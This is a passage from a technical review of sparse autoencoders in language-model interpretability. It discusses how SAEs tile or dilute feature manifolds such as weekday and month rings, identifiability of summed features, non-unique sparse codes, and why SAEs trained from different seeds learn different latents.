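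Dorrell also shows that if no data point has a residual longer than $\lambda$, adding another atom cannot lower the loss. On a ring with $N$ atoms, a point that activates two neighbouring atoms has a residual of length $\lambda/\cos(\pi/N)$, which is $1.41\lambda$ for four atoms and $1.009\lambda$ for 24. This is longer than $\lambda$ for any finite $N$, so another atom can always lower the loss. If the data are instead exactly seven weekday points, seven atoms leave residuals of exactly $\lambda$, so an eighth cannot lower the loss.

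No ray in a plane is privileged in itself, but with an L1 penalty and a wide enough dictionary, each ray that the data occupy can have its own atom. If the data occupy a few rays, as seven weekdays with varying intensity might, the data determine the atoms. If the data fill a continuum of directions, the number of atoms depends on the size of the dictionary. Gupta and colleagues found that in natural text the activations for one weekday scatter around their mean, so a real weekday plane probably lies between these two cases, and an eighth atom would still lower the loss a little.

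### Fewer active atoms than dimensions

TopK does have a reason to tile when the budget is tight. If a feature needs $d$ coordinates and only $k<d$ latents are active for it, the SAE must approximate each point from a $k$-dimensional slice of the subspace, and different points need different slices. Dalili and Mahdavi ask how many atoms it takes for every point of length $t$ to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. Their answer is that the number is at least

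$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

with a constant $C$ that depends on $d$, on $k$ and on how much of the sphere the feature fills. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ atoms does the job without error.

The proof compares areas. The points on the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of a slice spanned by $k$ atoms form a thin band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ such slices from $N$ atoms. Their bands must together cover the part of the sphere the feature occupies, so $N^k$ must be at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

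For a six-dimensional feature, the exponent is 5 with one active atom, 2 with two, 1 with three and 0.2 with five, so halving the error requires 32, 4, 2 and 1.15 times as many atoms, respectively. This increase is steep when $k$ is very small but becomes modest well before $k$ reaches $d$. For the ring, with $d=2$ and $k=1$, the constant is about 1, and an error of 0.13 requires at least eight lines through the origin. The equally spaced arrangement uses twelve, so the bound is off by only a factor of 1.5. An SAE with non-negative activations needs two atoms per line, one for each direction, which gives the 24 atoms in the table.

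The bound assumes local richness, meaning that the feature's points of length $t$ include a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. A ring in a plane satisfies this assumption, but a curve that winds through three or more dimensions does not, because a curve has no area. One atom can cover each short stretch of the curve, so the number of atoms needed grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the dimension of the subspace. Tiling such a curve therefore takes far fewer atoms than the bound suggests. It can also greatly reduce the number of active latents, since a curve that winds through ten dimensions may otherwise need up to ten at once.

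Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the budget on synthetic 768-dimensional activations. Each activation was the sum of four features from a set of 256 known features, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16. For a TopK SAE with 4,096 atoms, they counted how many atoms accounted for 90% of the SAE's contribution inside each feature's subspace.

| Dimension of the feature | Atoms used, 64 active latents | Atoms used, 32 active latents |
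|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

Nearly every count is about twice the dimension, as expected from a basis with an atom at each end of every axis. The exception is the largest features under the smaller budget, whose count jumped to 647. Even so, the SAE explained only 47% of the variance in their subspaces, compared with 93% under the larger budget. This fits the covering argument but is little evidence about spare latents, because the dictionary had almost none. Two atoms per dimension for 256 features averaging about eight dimensions comes to roughly 4,100 atoms.

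In a TopK autoencoder, the many features summed in a real activation share the same K active latents. Describing a weekday with one latent instead of two leaves the other free for another feature. This creates a pressure towards tiling that arguments about a single feature leave out.

### How features compete for latents

Every atom that refines a ring is one that some other feature goes without. Michaud and colleagues model this trade. They assume that each feature has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and that each latent serves a single feature. The expected loss is then a sum,

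$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents for it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when it has that many. Training amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is all it can use, and the best division gives one latent to each of the $N$ commonest features. A manifold can go on using latents. Michaud and colleagues let its loss fall as $n^{-\beta}$, and let the frequency of features fall with their rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best division, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which makes $n_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

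- If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the share of latents that find something new tends to zero.

For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent in the second case is 0.7, so multiplying the number of latents by ten multiplies the number of features found by only about five.

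A single manifold is enough to cause this. In their simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, all the others were single directions, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\beta$ was much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. A hand calculation that balances the gains with $\beta=0.05$ gives nearly the same number of features, 2.9 million.

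It is unclear whether real features have such a low $\beta$. The ring is a mild case. Its excess cost falls as $1/N^2$, so the gain from each further atom shrinks as $1/N^3$, as it would if $\beta$ were 2. Michaud and colleagues found the slow curves on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05. Even there, the power law can't continue indefinitely because the L1 cost has a floor, so extrapolating it to 97 million latents probably exaggerates the danger.

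The estimate of $\alpha$ is even less reliable. They sorted the latents of two of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 by how often each one fires. The slopes were −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpreted as an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But if frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, these slopes imply an $\alpha$ of about −0.3 and −0.4, on the harmless side of the threshold for any positive $\beta$. They also point out that latent frequencies are not feature frequencies, since tiling would turn one common feature into many rarer latents. They leave open whether real SAEs are in the bad regime.

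They also looked for the tiles directly. A fine tiling puts atoms close together, so many latents should have a near neighbour in the dictionary. In Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they checked, those neighbours never fired. This counts against very fine tiling of low-dimensional features. The test could not detect a coarse tiling, because neighbours in an eight-atom ring have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

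### Rings whose radius varies

So far every point has been the same distance from the origin, but the real weekday rings are closer to cones. When Michaud and colleagues drew points with radii between 0.5 and 2, the loss curves levelled off at about $2d$ latents, which is again one atom at each end of every axis, or four for a plane. This happened with both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. They regard this as their most important observation, and as probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not use up an SAE's dictionary in practice.

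This seems to contradict Dorrell. Points at different distances along one ray can share an atom, so in the wide limit a varying radius should not affect tiling.

The encoder is the most likely explanation. Dorrell's codes can be chosen freely, whereas a latent in a ReLU SAE fires wherever $w\cdot h + b$ is positive, with $w$ and $b$ fixed. A latent needs a negative bias to fire on an arc narrower than a half-plane, but the width of that arc then depends on the radius. If $w$ has length one and the bias is −0.71, the latent fires within 45 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 69 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. No negative bias gives the same arc at every radius. With a bias of zero, the latent fires over a half-plane at all radii, which works for a basis but not for a tiling.

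If this is right, the early plateau should not appear with TopK. A TopK encoder keeps the largest activations, and without biases, lengthening the input does not change their order, so its atoms can divide a cone by angle at every intensity. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK here, so this is still a prediction.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Up to this point there have been two ways to represent a ring, with a basis or with tiles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define the alternatives for any manifold $M$. They call $M$ captured at precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed set $S$ of atoms, no larger than the dimension $k_M$ of the feature subspace, reconstructs every point of it:

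$$\Big\lVert h-\sum_{j\in S} a_j(h)\,d_j\Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } h \text{ in } M .$$

If the SAE uses more atoms than that, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the supports for different points hardly overlap, so different atoms become active along the manifold. In dilution, several atoms fire for each point and the supports overlap heavily, yet no group as small as $k_M$ accounts for the whole manifold. They compare tiling to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They see dilution as the awkward case because the joint activity preserves the geometry, but no single latent or small group of latents captures it.

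Under this definition, two non-negative atoms can cover a ring only if the SAE moves its origin, and four atoms exceed the limit, even though most people would call them a good basis.

They also prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures the manifold to within a small multiple of the reconstruction error if that error is small, some $k$ atoms span the subspace, and no two atoms in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a ring, $k = 2$ and the limit is 1/3. The absolute cosine similarity is 0.71 between neighbours in an eight-atom tiling and 1 between the two ends of a signed axis, so neither arrangement meets the condition. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries with no surplus atoms for the ring, whereas the L1 results suggest that an L1 penalty favours adding them.

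To see which case arises in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic set of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices. Each input summed points from four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such inputs, with $k$ from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few atoms whose directions explained most of its variance, kept only those atoms' entries in the code, and measured how much of the manifold's true contribution the reduced code recovered.

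Shattering occurred at low $k$, capture at intermediate $k$, and dilution at high $k$, where many redundant atoms fire for each point. The capture score peaked near $k=4$, which is a little hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so four active manifolds need about ten coordinates on average. At $k=4$ an SAE has only one active latent per active manifold, so it can hardly keep a fixed group of two or three firing together. A separate analysis of which atoms fire together sorted them most cleanly by manifold at $k$ between 8 and 16, closer to the estimate of ten. With 126 dimensions in total, the manifolds also just about fit into the space without superposition, which makes this test easier than one on a language model.

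### Measurements in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Besides L1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, they trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each input, and Matryoshka SAEs require nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input alone. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The manifolds came from prompts that vary one attribute, such as a temperature, an age, a year, a colour or a day of the week.

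They found no compact group of atoms. The explained variance kept rising until the number of atoms allowed per manifold was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace, and they conclude that the SAEs dilute the manifolds. Individual latents covered local regions with smooth, overlapping profiles. For years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

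*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of this work was done, gives a more familiar example, the temperature manifold. A latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

The curve of explained variance averages over manifolds and SAE types, so it can't show whether L1 SAEs dilute more than TopK SAEs, which is the comparison the theory makes interesting. Non-negative activations would also produce some of the excess of atoms over subspace dimensions, since covering both signs of each basis direction takes up to twice as many atoms as dimensions. The prompts don't isolate concepts perfectly either. For example, the 420 weekday prompts also mention a time, so some of the atoms may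 represent the time instead of the weekday.

The weekday plots support the account of the encoder given above. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the ring and coloured each by its most active latent. All the SAE types divided the space by day, but the TopK SAEs separated the days by angle and the L1 SAEs with flat boundaries, as fixed thresholds would.

Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar pattern for the months in the L1 SAE that Engels and colleagues published for Mistral 7B. Seventy-seven of its latents responded to month names and rarely to other words, which is far more latents than a basis needs and far more than one per month. Twelve of these were dominant somewhere on the ring, but they accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation, and the rest was spread over the other 65.

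The surplus looked smaller when they grouped similar atoms across the whole dictionary. For each group with more than three atoms, they counted the dimensions that hold 80% of the group's variance. The median group had 1.67 times as many atoms as dimensions in the Mistral SAE and 2.18 times as many in an SAE for GPT-2. Part of that surplus arises because the 80% cut-off leaves out some real dimensions. But the ratios could also be too low, because grouping by similarity misses atoms that cover the same manifold from different directions. The months may be an extreme case because they are a common, sharply defined concept for which a wide dictionary can use dozens of latents.

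## Activations that sum several features

A real activation rarely contains only one feature. In the sparse-sum picture, the activation for the token "Tuesday" is the sum of a point in the weekday plane and points from whatever other subspaces the context brings in, and a researcher sees only the total. To recover the parts, the researcher must determine which features are present and where each one lies within its own region, two questions that Fel and colleagues separate in *Structuring Sparsity*. Even in a single subspace, rotation leaves part of the second question open. In a sum, the division into subspaces can also be ambiguous.

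### Adding sets of points

The Minkowski sum of two sets $A$ and $B$ contains every point that results from adding a point of $A$ to a point of $B$:

$$A \oplus B = \{\,a+b : a\in A,\ b\in B\,\}.$$

A horizontal segment plus a vertical one gives a filled rectangle. A ring plus a segment perpendicular to its plane gives the wall of a cylinder, and two rings in perpendicular planes give a torus in four dimensions.

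The sum of two subspaces is usually much larger than their union. For example, adding points from two different lines through the origin can produce any point in the plane containing them. Fel and colleagues tested a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) on synthetic activations with known features. MFA learns many subspaces but treats each activation as a draw from only one of them, and it recovered about 38% of the variance of each true feature's contribution. When they kept the learned subspaces but added up their contributions, recovery rose to about 88%. MFA had therefore found roughly the right subspaces but combined them incorrectly.

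### Different parts with the same sum

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) proposes that the activations of the vision model DINOv2 form a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes, which are solid shapes with flat sides and corners, such as triangles and cubes. Each activation is then the sum of one point from each polytope. One polytope might hold animals and another colours, with a typical example at each corner. The argument is based on attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which stays inside a polytope, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. This is a working hypothesis, with preliminary evidence from one model.

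They then prove that the set of possible activations does not, in general, determine the polytopes. Their example is a rectangle of width $2a$ and height $2b$ centred on the origin, which is the sum of a horizontal segment from $-a$ to $a$ and a vertical one from $-b$ to $b$. For any fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$[-a,a] = [-\alpha a,\ \alpha a]\ \oplus\ [-(1-\alpha)a,\ (1-\alpha)a],$$

because adding a number from each shorter interval gives every number from $-a$ to $a$ and none beyond. With $a=3$, $b=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac13$, the same rectangle is the sum of horizontal segments of lengths 2 and 4 and a vertical segment of length 2. Every other $\alpha$ gives another set of three segments, and cutting the pieces again gives sets of four or more. Single points become ambiguous too. The point $(1,0)$ could come from 1 on the short horizontal segment and 0 on the long one, or from $-1$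 and 2.

The general proof uses support functions. The support function of a convex set gives how far the set extends in each direction, and it determines the set completely. When two sets are added, their support functions add too, because the farthest point of the sum in any direction is the sum of the two farthest points. Dividing a set into parts therefore amounts to writing its support function as a sum of others, and there are usually many ways to do that. However, the proof's condition is slightly too weak. It requires only that the remainder after a subtraction be non-negative, but the remainder must also be the support function of some convex set. For example, subtracting the support function of a short diagonal segment from that of a square leaves a non-negative remainder, but no convex set plus a diagonal segment makes a square.

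The segments that sum to the rectangle can vary in length and number, but all of them are horizontal or vertical. Their directions can't vary because every edge of a sum of segments is parallel to one of the segments, although Fel and colleagues word their result as though the directions could vary too. If each concept were a segment, we could read the concept directions from the outline of the data.

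The decomposition of other polytopes is more ambiguous. If an equilateral triangle has corners at distance 1 from its centre, its Minkowski sum with an upside-down copy of itself is a regular hexagon with corners at distance 1.73. Three segments of length 1.73, parallel to the triangle's sides, add up to the same hexagon. The hexagon can therefore be described as the sum of two concepts with three typical cases each, or of three concepts that each vary along a line.

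The discussion so far covers only which activations can occur. A researcher also knows how often they occur, which helps identify the features but isn't always enough. If positions are uniform and independent, the sum of two parallel segments of length 1 puts twice as many points near the centre as one segment of length 2 does. Yet a uniform position between $-1$ and $1$ is also the sum of a coin flip between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and an independent uniform position between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Similarly, a year is the sum of a decade and a final digit.

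### Several codes for one point

Knowing the dictionary is not always enough to determine which atoms are active, either. Nelson and colleagues study continuous encoders that use at most $k$ atoms per input. They prove that for any $k\ge2$ there is a dictionary with which every such encoder can be replaced by another such encoder that produces exactly the same reconstructions but activates different atoms on some inputs. The only exceptions are encoders whose reconstructions are all perpendicular to one particular plane.

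The smallest case has $k=2$ and four atoms in a plane. Let them be $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$, $d_3=(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $d_4=(1,2)/\sqrt5$. Any two of them span the plane, so the point $(1,1)$ has six exact codes, one for each pair.

| Active atoms | Activations | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1, d_2$ | 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| $d_3, d_4$ | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.49 |
| $d_1, d_4$ | 0.50, 1.12 | 1.62 |
| $d_2, d_3$ | 0.50, 1.12 | 1.62 |
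| $d_1, d_3$ | −1, 2.24 | 3.24 |
| $d_2, d_4$ | −1, 2.24 | 3.24 |

The theorem allows negative activations. An SAE that forbids them rules out the last two codes, leaving four. The proof rewrites any encoder's reconstruction in two ways, once with $d_1$ and $d_2$ and once with $d_3$ and $d_4$. Unless the reconstruction is zero, these two versions have different supports, so the original encoder's support must differ from at least one of them.

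With TopK and $k=2$, all of these codes tie. An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of $d_3$ and $d_4$, the two atoms on either side of the point. In three or more dimensions, codes can also tie under L1. One example uses the four atoms $(1,0,1)$, $(-1,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,-1,1)$, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The first two sum to $(0,0,\sqrt2)$, as do the last two, and both codes have an L1 norm of 2.

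This is an existence theorem, and its dictionary is unusual because all of its atoms lie in $k$ dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that such negative results establish failures in specified models, not in every trained dictionary. Still, the failure comes from having more than two atoms in a plane, and a tiled ring has this property. Where an SAE has tiled a plane, a TopK objective that allows two active latents there does not determine which two are used.

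### When the parts separate

All six codes in the table add up to $(1,1)$, so the ambiguity disappears if the whole plane counts as one unit. What remains is whether an activation determines how much each subspace contributes. That depends on the angles between subspaces. Let the coherence $\mu$ be the largest cosine between a unit vector in one feature's subspace and a unit vector in another's. It is 0 if all the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if two of them share a direction. If at most $s$ features are active at once, Dalili and Mahdavi assume

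$$s<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

With $\mu=0.1$ the right-hand side is 5.5, so up to five features may be active. With $\mu=0.2$ it is 3, which allows two.

To see why, suppose one activation had two different decompositions, each with at most $s$ features. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most $2s$ vectors, each in its own subspace, that add up to zero without all being zero. Let $v$ be the longest, with length $M$. The other vectors must cancel $v$, but there are at most $2s-1$ of them, and each has a component of at most $\mu M$ along $v$. So $\mu(2s-1)$ must be at least 1, which contradicts the condition.

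The argument assumes that the subspaces are known and the activation has no noise. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a stronger result for that setting, that a greedy search finds the right subspaces by repeatedly picking the one that best explains what is left of the activation. An SAE encoder has to choose all its latents in one pass, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave open whether a learned encoder chooses correctly. Projecting the activation onto the weekday plane is not enough, because with $\mu=0.1$ and four other active features of length 1, the projection may be off by as much as 0.4.

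The condition is also strict. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 model activates 20 groups of six directions per token, which would require $\mu$ below 0.026. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically have a coherence of about 0.15, which guarantees uniqueness for only three active features. But the guarantee covers the worst case, in which the contributions of all the other features add up to imitate one feature. With random subspaces, two different sets of 20 groups span at most 240 of the 768 dimensions, so they almost surely cannot produce the same activation, and the decomposition is still unique. Subspaces in a trained network are not random, and related concepts may lie close together, so neither calculation establishes whether the decomposition is unique in GPT-2.

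Training also has to find the subspaces, which requires features to appear in different combinations. Suppose the weekday plane $W$ appears with a tense plane $T$ in some texts and with a place plane $P$ in others. The first group of activations spans the four-dimensional space $W\oplus T$, and the second spans $W\oplus P$. If the three planes are independent, these spaces have only $W$ in common, so the data identify $W$ even though it never appears alone.

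Nelson and colleagues use this argument for individual atoms. They assume that for every atom there are two observed supports that share that atom and nothing else, and that no two atoms always occur together. They also need the atoms in any two observed supports to be nearly perpendicular as a group, in the sense that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

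for every code $z$ that uses only those atoms, with some $\delta$ below 1. At $\delta=0.2$, the spans of two supports with no atom in common are at least 70 degrees apart. The four atoms in the plane fail for every such $\delta$, because the difference between two codes for the same point is a non-zero $z$ with $Dz=0$.

Another of their assumptions, that the activations on each support fill a solid region, fits curved features badly. Nelson and colleagues strengthened this assumption after checking their proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and finding a gap. They regard data with fewer degrees of freedom than active atoms as pathological, but such data is normal for manifolds. For example, a ring of fixed radius has one degree of freedom but needs two coordinates, so the theorem doesn't cover an SAE that captures it with two atoms.

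### Shared directions and seams

If two subspaces overlap, the data cannot say which feature owns the shared part. Let one feature fill the plane of the first two axes and another the plane of the second and third. Then

$$(1,1,1) = (1,t,0) + (0,1-t,1)$$

for every $t$. Both features are active whatever $t$ is, so counting active features doesn't help. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues point out that overlap is unavoidable once the dimensions of the active features add up to more than the activation space has, which for groups of six in GPT-2 means more than 128 active groups. They expect trained networks to avoid overlap well before that, since shared directions are interference.

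When features don't overlap exactly, their parts of the sum become gradually harder to separate as the angle between the features shrinks. If two one-dimensional features lie 18 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.95), estimating each part can amplify noise in the activation by a factor of 3.2, compared with no amplification at 90 degrees.

Sums of features also form strata, and problems arise where the strata meet. Activations with only a weekday feature lie in a plane. Activations with a weekday and a tense lie in a four-dimensional piece, which meets the plane where the tense contribution shrinks to zero. Near the plane, noise can hide whether the tense feature is active. The estimated contributions may still be nearly right, but the inferred set of active features, and so the apparent dimension, can be wrong. An L1 penalty sets small coordinates to zero, which moves these activations onto the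 plane. TopK can make the opposite error by using a spare latent to fit noise.

Two features' planes can also cross along a line. If an input has one active feature and its activation falls on that line, either feature could have produced it. More data would locate both planes more precisely, but it would not determine which feature produced that activation.

### Concepts that always appear together

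Suppose the weekday and the clock time are each represented in a plane, and no text in the dataset mentions one without the other. If their values vary freely, the activations fill a single four-dimensional subspace. Any two planes that together span this subspace describe every activation exactly, with two active features each time. A plane in four dimensions has four free parameters, because each of its two axes can tilt towards each of the two remaining dimensions. The table shows how much freedom remains in choosing the two planes.

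| Which texts occur | Free parameters, planes at any angle | Free parameters, perpendicular planes |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday and time always together | 8 | 4 |
| Weekday sometimes alone, time never | 4 | 0 |
| Each sometimes without the other | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the texts that mention only a weekday determine the weekday plane. The time plane can still tilt towards it by any amount, because the weekday coordinates can change to compensate. Cases like this, where only one of the two features occurs alone, are probably common, since a specific concept often implies a general one, as a poodle implies a dog. Requiring the planes to be perpendicular determines the time plane, but this requirement is a convention, and it gives the wrong plane if the network's own planes are not perpendicular.

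These counts assume that the values fill the four dimensions without forming a shape that identifies the planes. Two rings whose positions vary independently form a torus, and the two true planes are the only ones in which every point projects to a constant distance from the centre. The shape could then reveal planes that co-occurrence does not. If the two positions always change together, the points form a single loop, and whether to call it one concept or two is a choice of description.

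Fel and colleagues found a loop of this kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curves of different orientations. A single group of directions in their block-sparse model responded to all the orientations. As a curve turned through a full circle, the group's contribution went round once in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third, and these three planes held 89% of its variance. The components in the three planes all depend on the curve's orientation and appear together whenever a curve does, so co-occurrence gives no reason to split them into three features. Fel and colleagues treat them as one manifold.

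In principle, two concepts can be separated even if they rarely appear apart. Nelson and colleagues require only that the probability of separate appearances be above zero. A training objective may need them to be far more common. In the toy model with planted axes, the L1 penalty favoured the diagonals until about 22% of the inputs contained only one feature.

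## Why autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree

A number called the random seed determines the random weights that training starts from. If several dictionaries tie, the seed can decide which one an SAE learns. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds would then find the same subspaces but place different atoms inside them. SAEs from different seeds do learn different atoms, sometimes for more than half of the dictionary, but it is much less clear that ambiguous axes are the reason.

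### Matching latents between two runs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so comparing two runs requires first matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which are the weights each latent applies to an activation to compute its value. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of at most 45.6 degrees.

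Their first two SAEs had 32,768 latents each and read the output of a feed-forward layer in the small model Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, yet they shared only 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. The latents fell into two clusters, close matches and "orphans" whose partners were nearly unrelated to them. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that agreement is still usually below 50%.

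Some orphans have a clear meaning, so a single run can miss an interpretable feature. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other run, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to a few characters inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less when they had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and agreed more after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. We would expect this difference if ties cause the disagreement, since L1 distinguishes between many dictionaries that tie under TopK. But we would also expect it from Dorrell's result that wide L1 dictionaries have no bad local optima.

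Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function being nonconvex, so it can have many separate low points. This explanation is true but doesn't settle the cause, because two rotated dictionaries with equal loss are also separate low points. They also mention that SAEs might break up an intrinsically multidimensional feature in different ways, and this section tests that explanation.

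### How often one latent comes back

With only two runs, we cannot distinguish a latent that always reappears from one that reappears half the time. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They trained every SAE on the same billion tokens in the same order.

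They picked one SAE as an anchor and compared each of its atoms $e_i^{(0)}$ with the atoms $e_j^{(k)}$ of the other 95. The reappearance probability of an atom is the share of those SAEs that contain at least one close match:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if $\hat p_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning at most four of the 95 SAEs contain a match, and stable if it is at least 0.95, meaning at least 91 do. The matching rule allows several atoms to match the same partner, but requiring one-to-one matches changed almost none of them.

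Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, so about 75% of latents should match between two runs. This is much higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia, but they also required the encoder directions to match, and their dictionaries were twice as wide.

The next table compares types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once.

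| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAE is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations worst. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, so good reconstruction doesn't require as much disagreement as TopK shows.

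Not every study finds L1 more stable. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and found that TopK and BatchTopK agreed most across seeds. Matched TopK atoms had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.80. They averaged over all pairs without a threshold, and the ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly. They also tuned each type for agreement. These choices may explain part of the difference, so I would not treat the ranking of SAE types as settled.

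The size of the unstable group also varies with the model and layer. With TopK SAEs of the same width, it was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% at layer 10 and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Longer training shrinks the group, but when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share at GPT-2's layer 7 levelled off at about 8%.

SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights served as a control. Hardly any of their latents were stable, so the stable latents of the trained GPT-2 depend on structure that its training created. Automatic explanation scores do not reveal this difference, because many latents from the random model also scored high.

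### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. At this rate, the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in the main setting make up only about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token. Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much each group matters by switching off four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower firing rate and smaller activations. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones clearly damaged both.

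Unstable latents also respond to substrings more often than stable ones do, and to phrases less often. A language model wrote a short explanation for each latent, and "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tro" or containing "wr", and typical stable ones on "no longer" or on reflexive pronouns. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy on a test of 100 latents.

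GPT-2's unstable latents look little like the weekday ring. Most of them fire rarely and weakly, in response to spelling. Spelling might occupy a shared subspace, in which "starts with Tro" and "starts with Tor" are two ways of dividing the same region, but the explanations do not establish this.

### The evidence for an ambiguous basis

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable atoms are different bases for a region of activation space that all the runs share. They begin with the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of atoms really uses. Put the atoms in a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the atoms spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and divide each by their total to get $p_k$. Then

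$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

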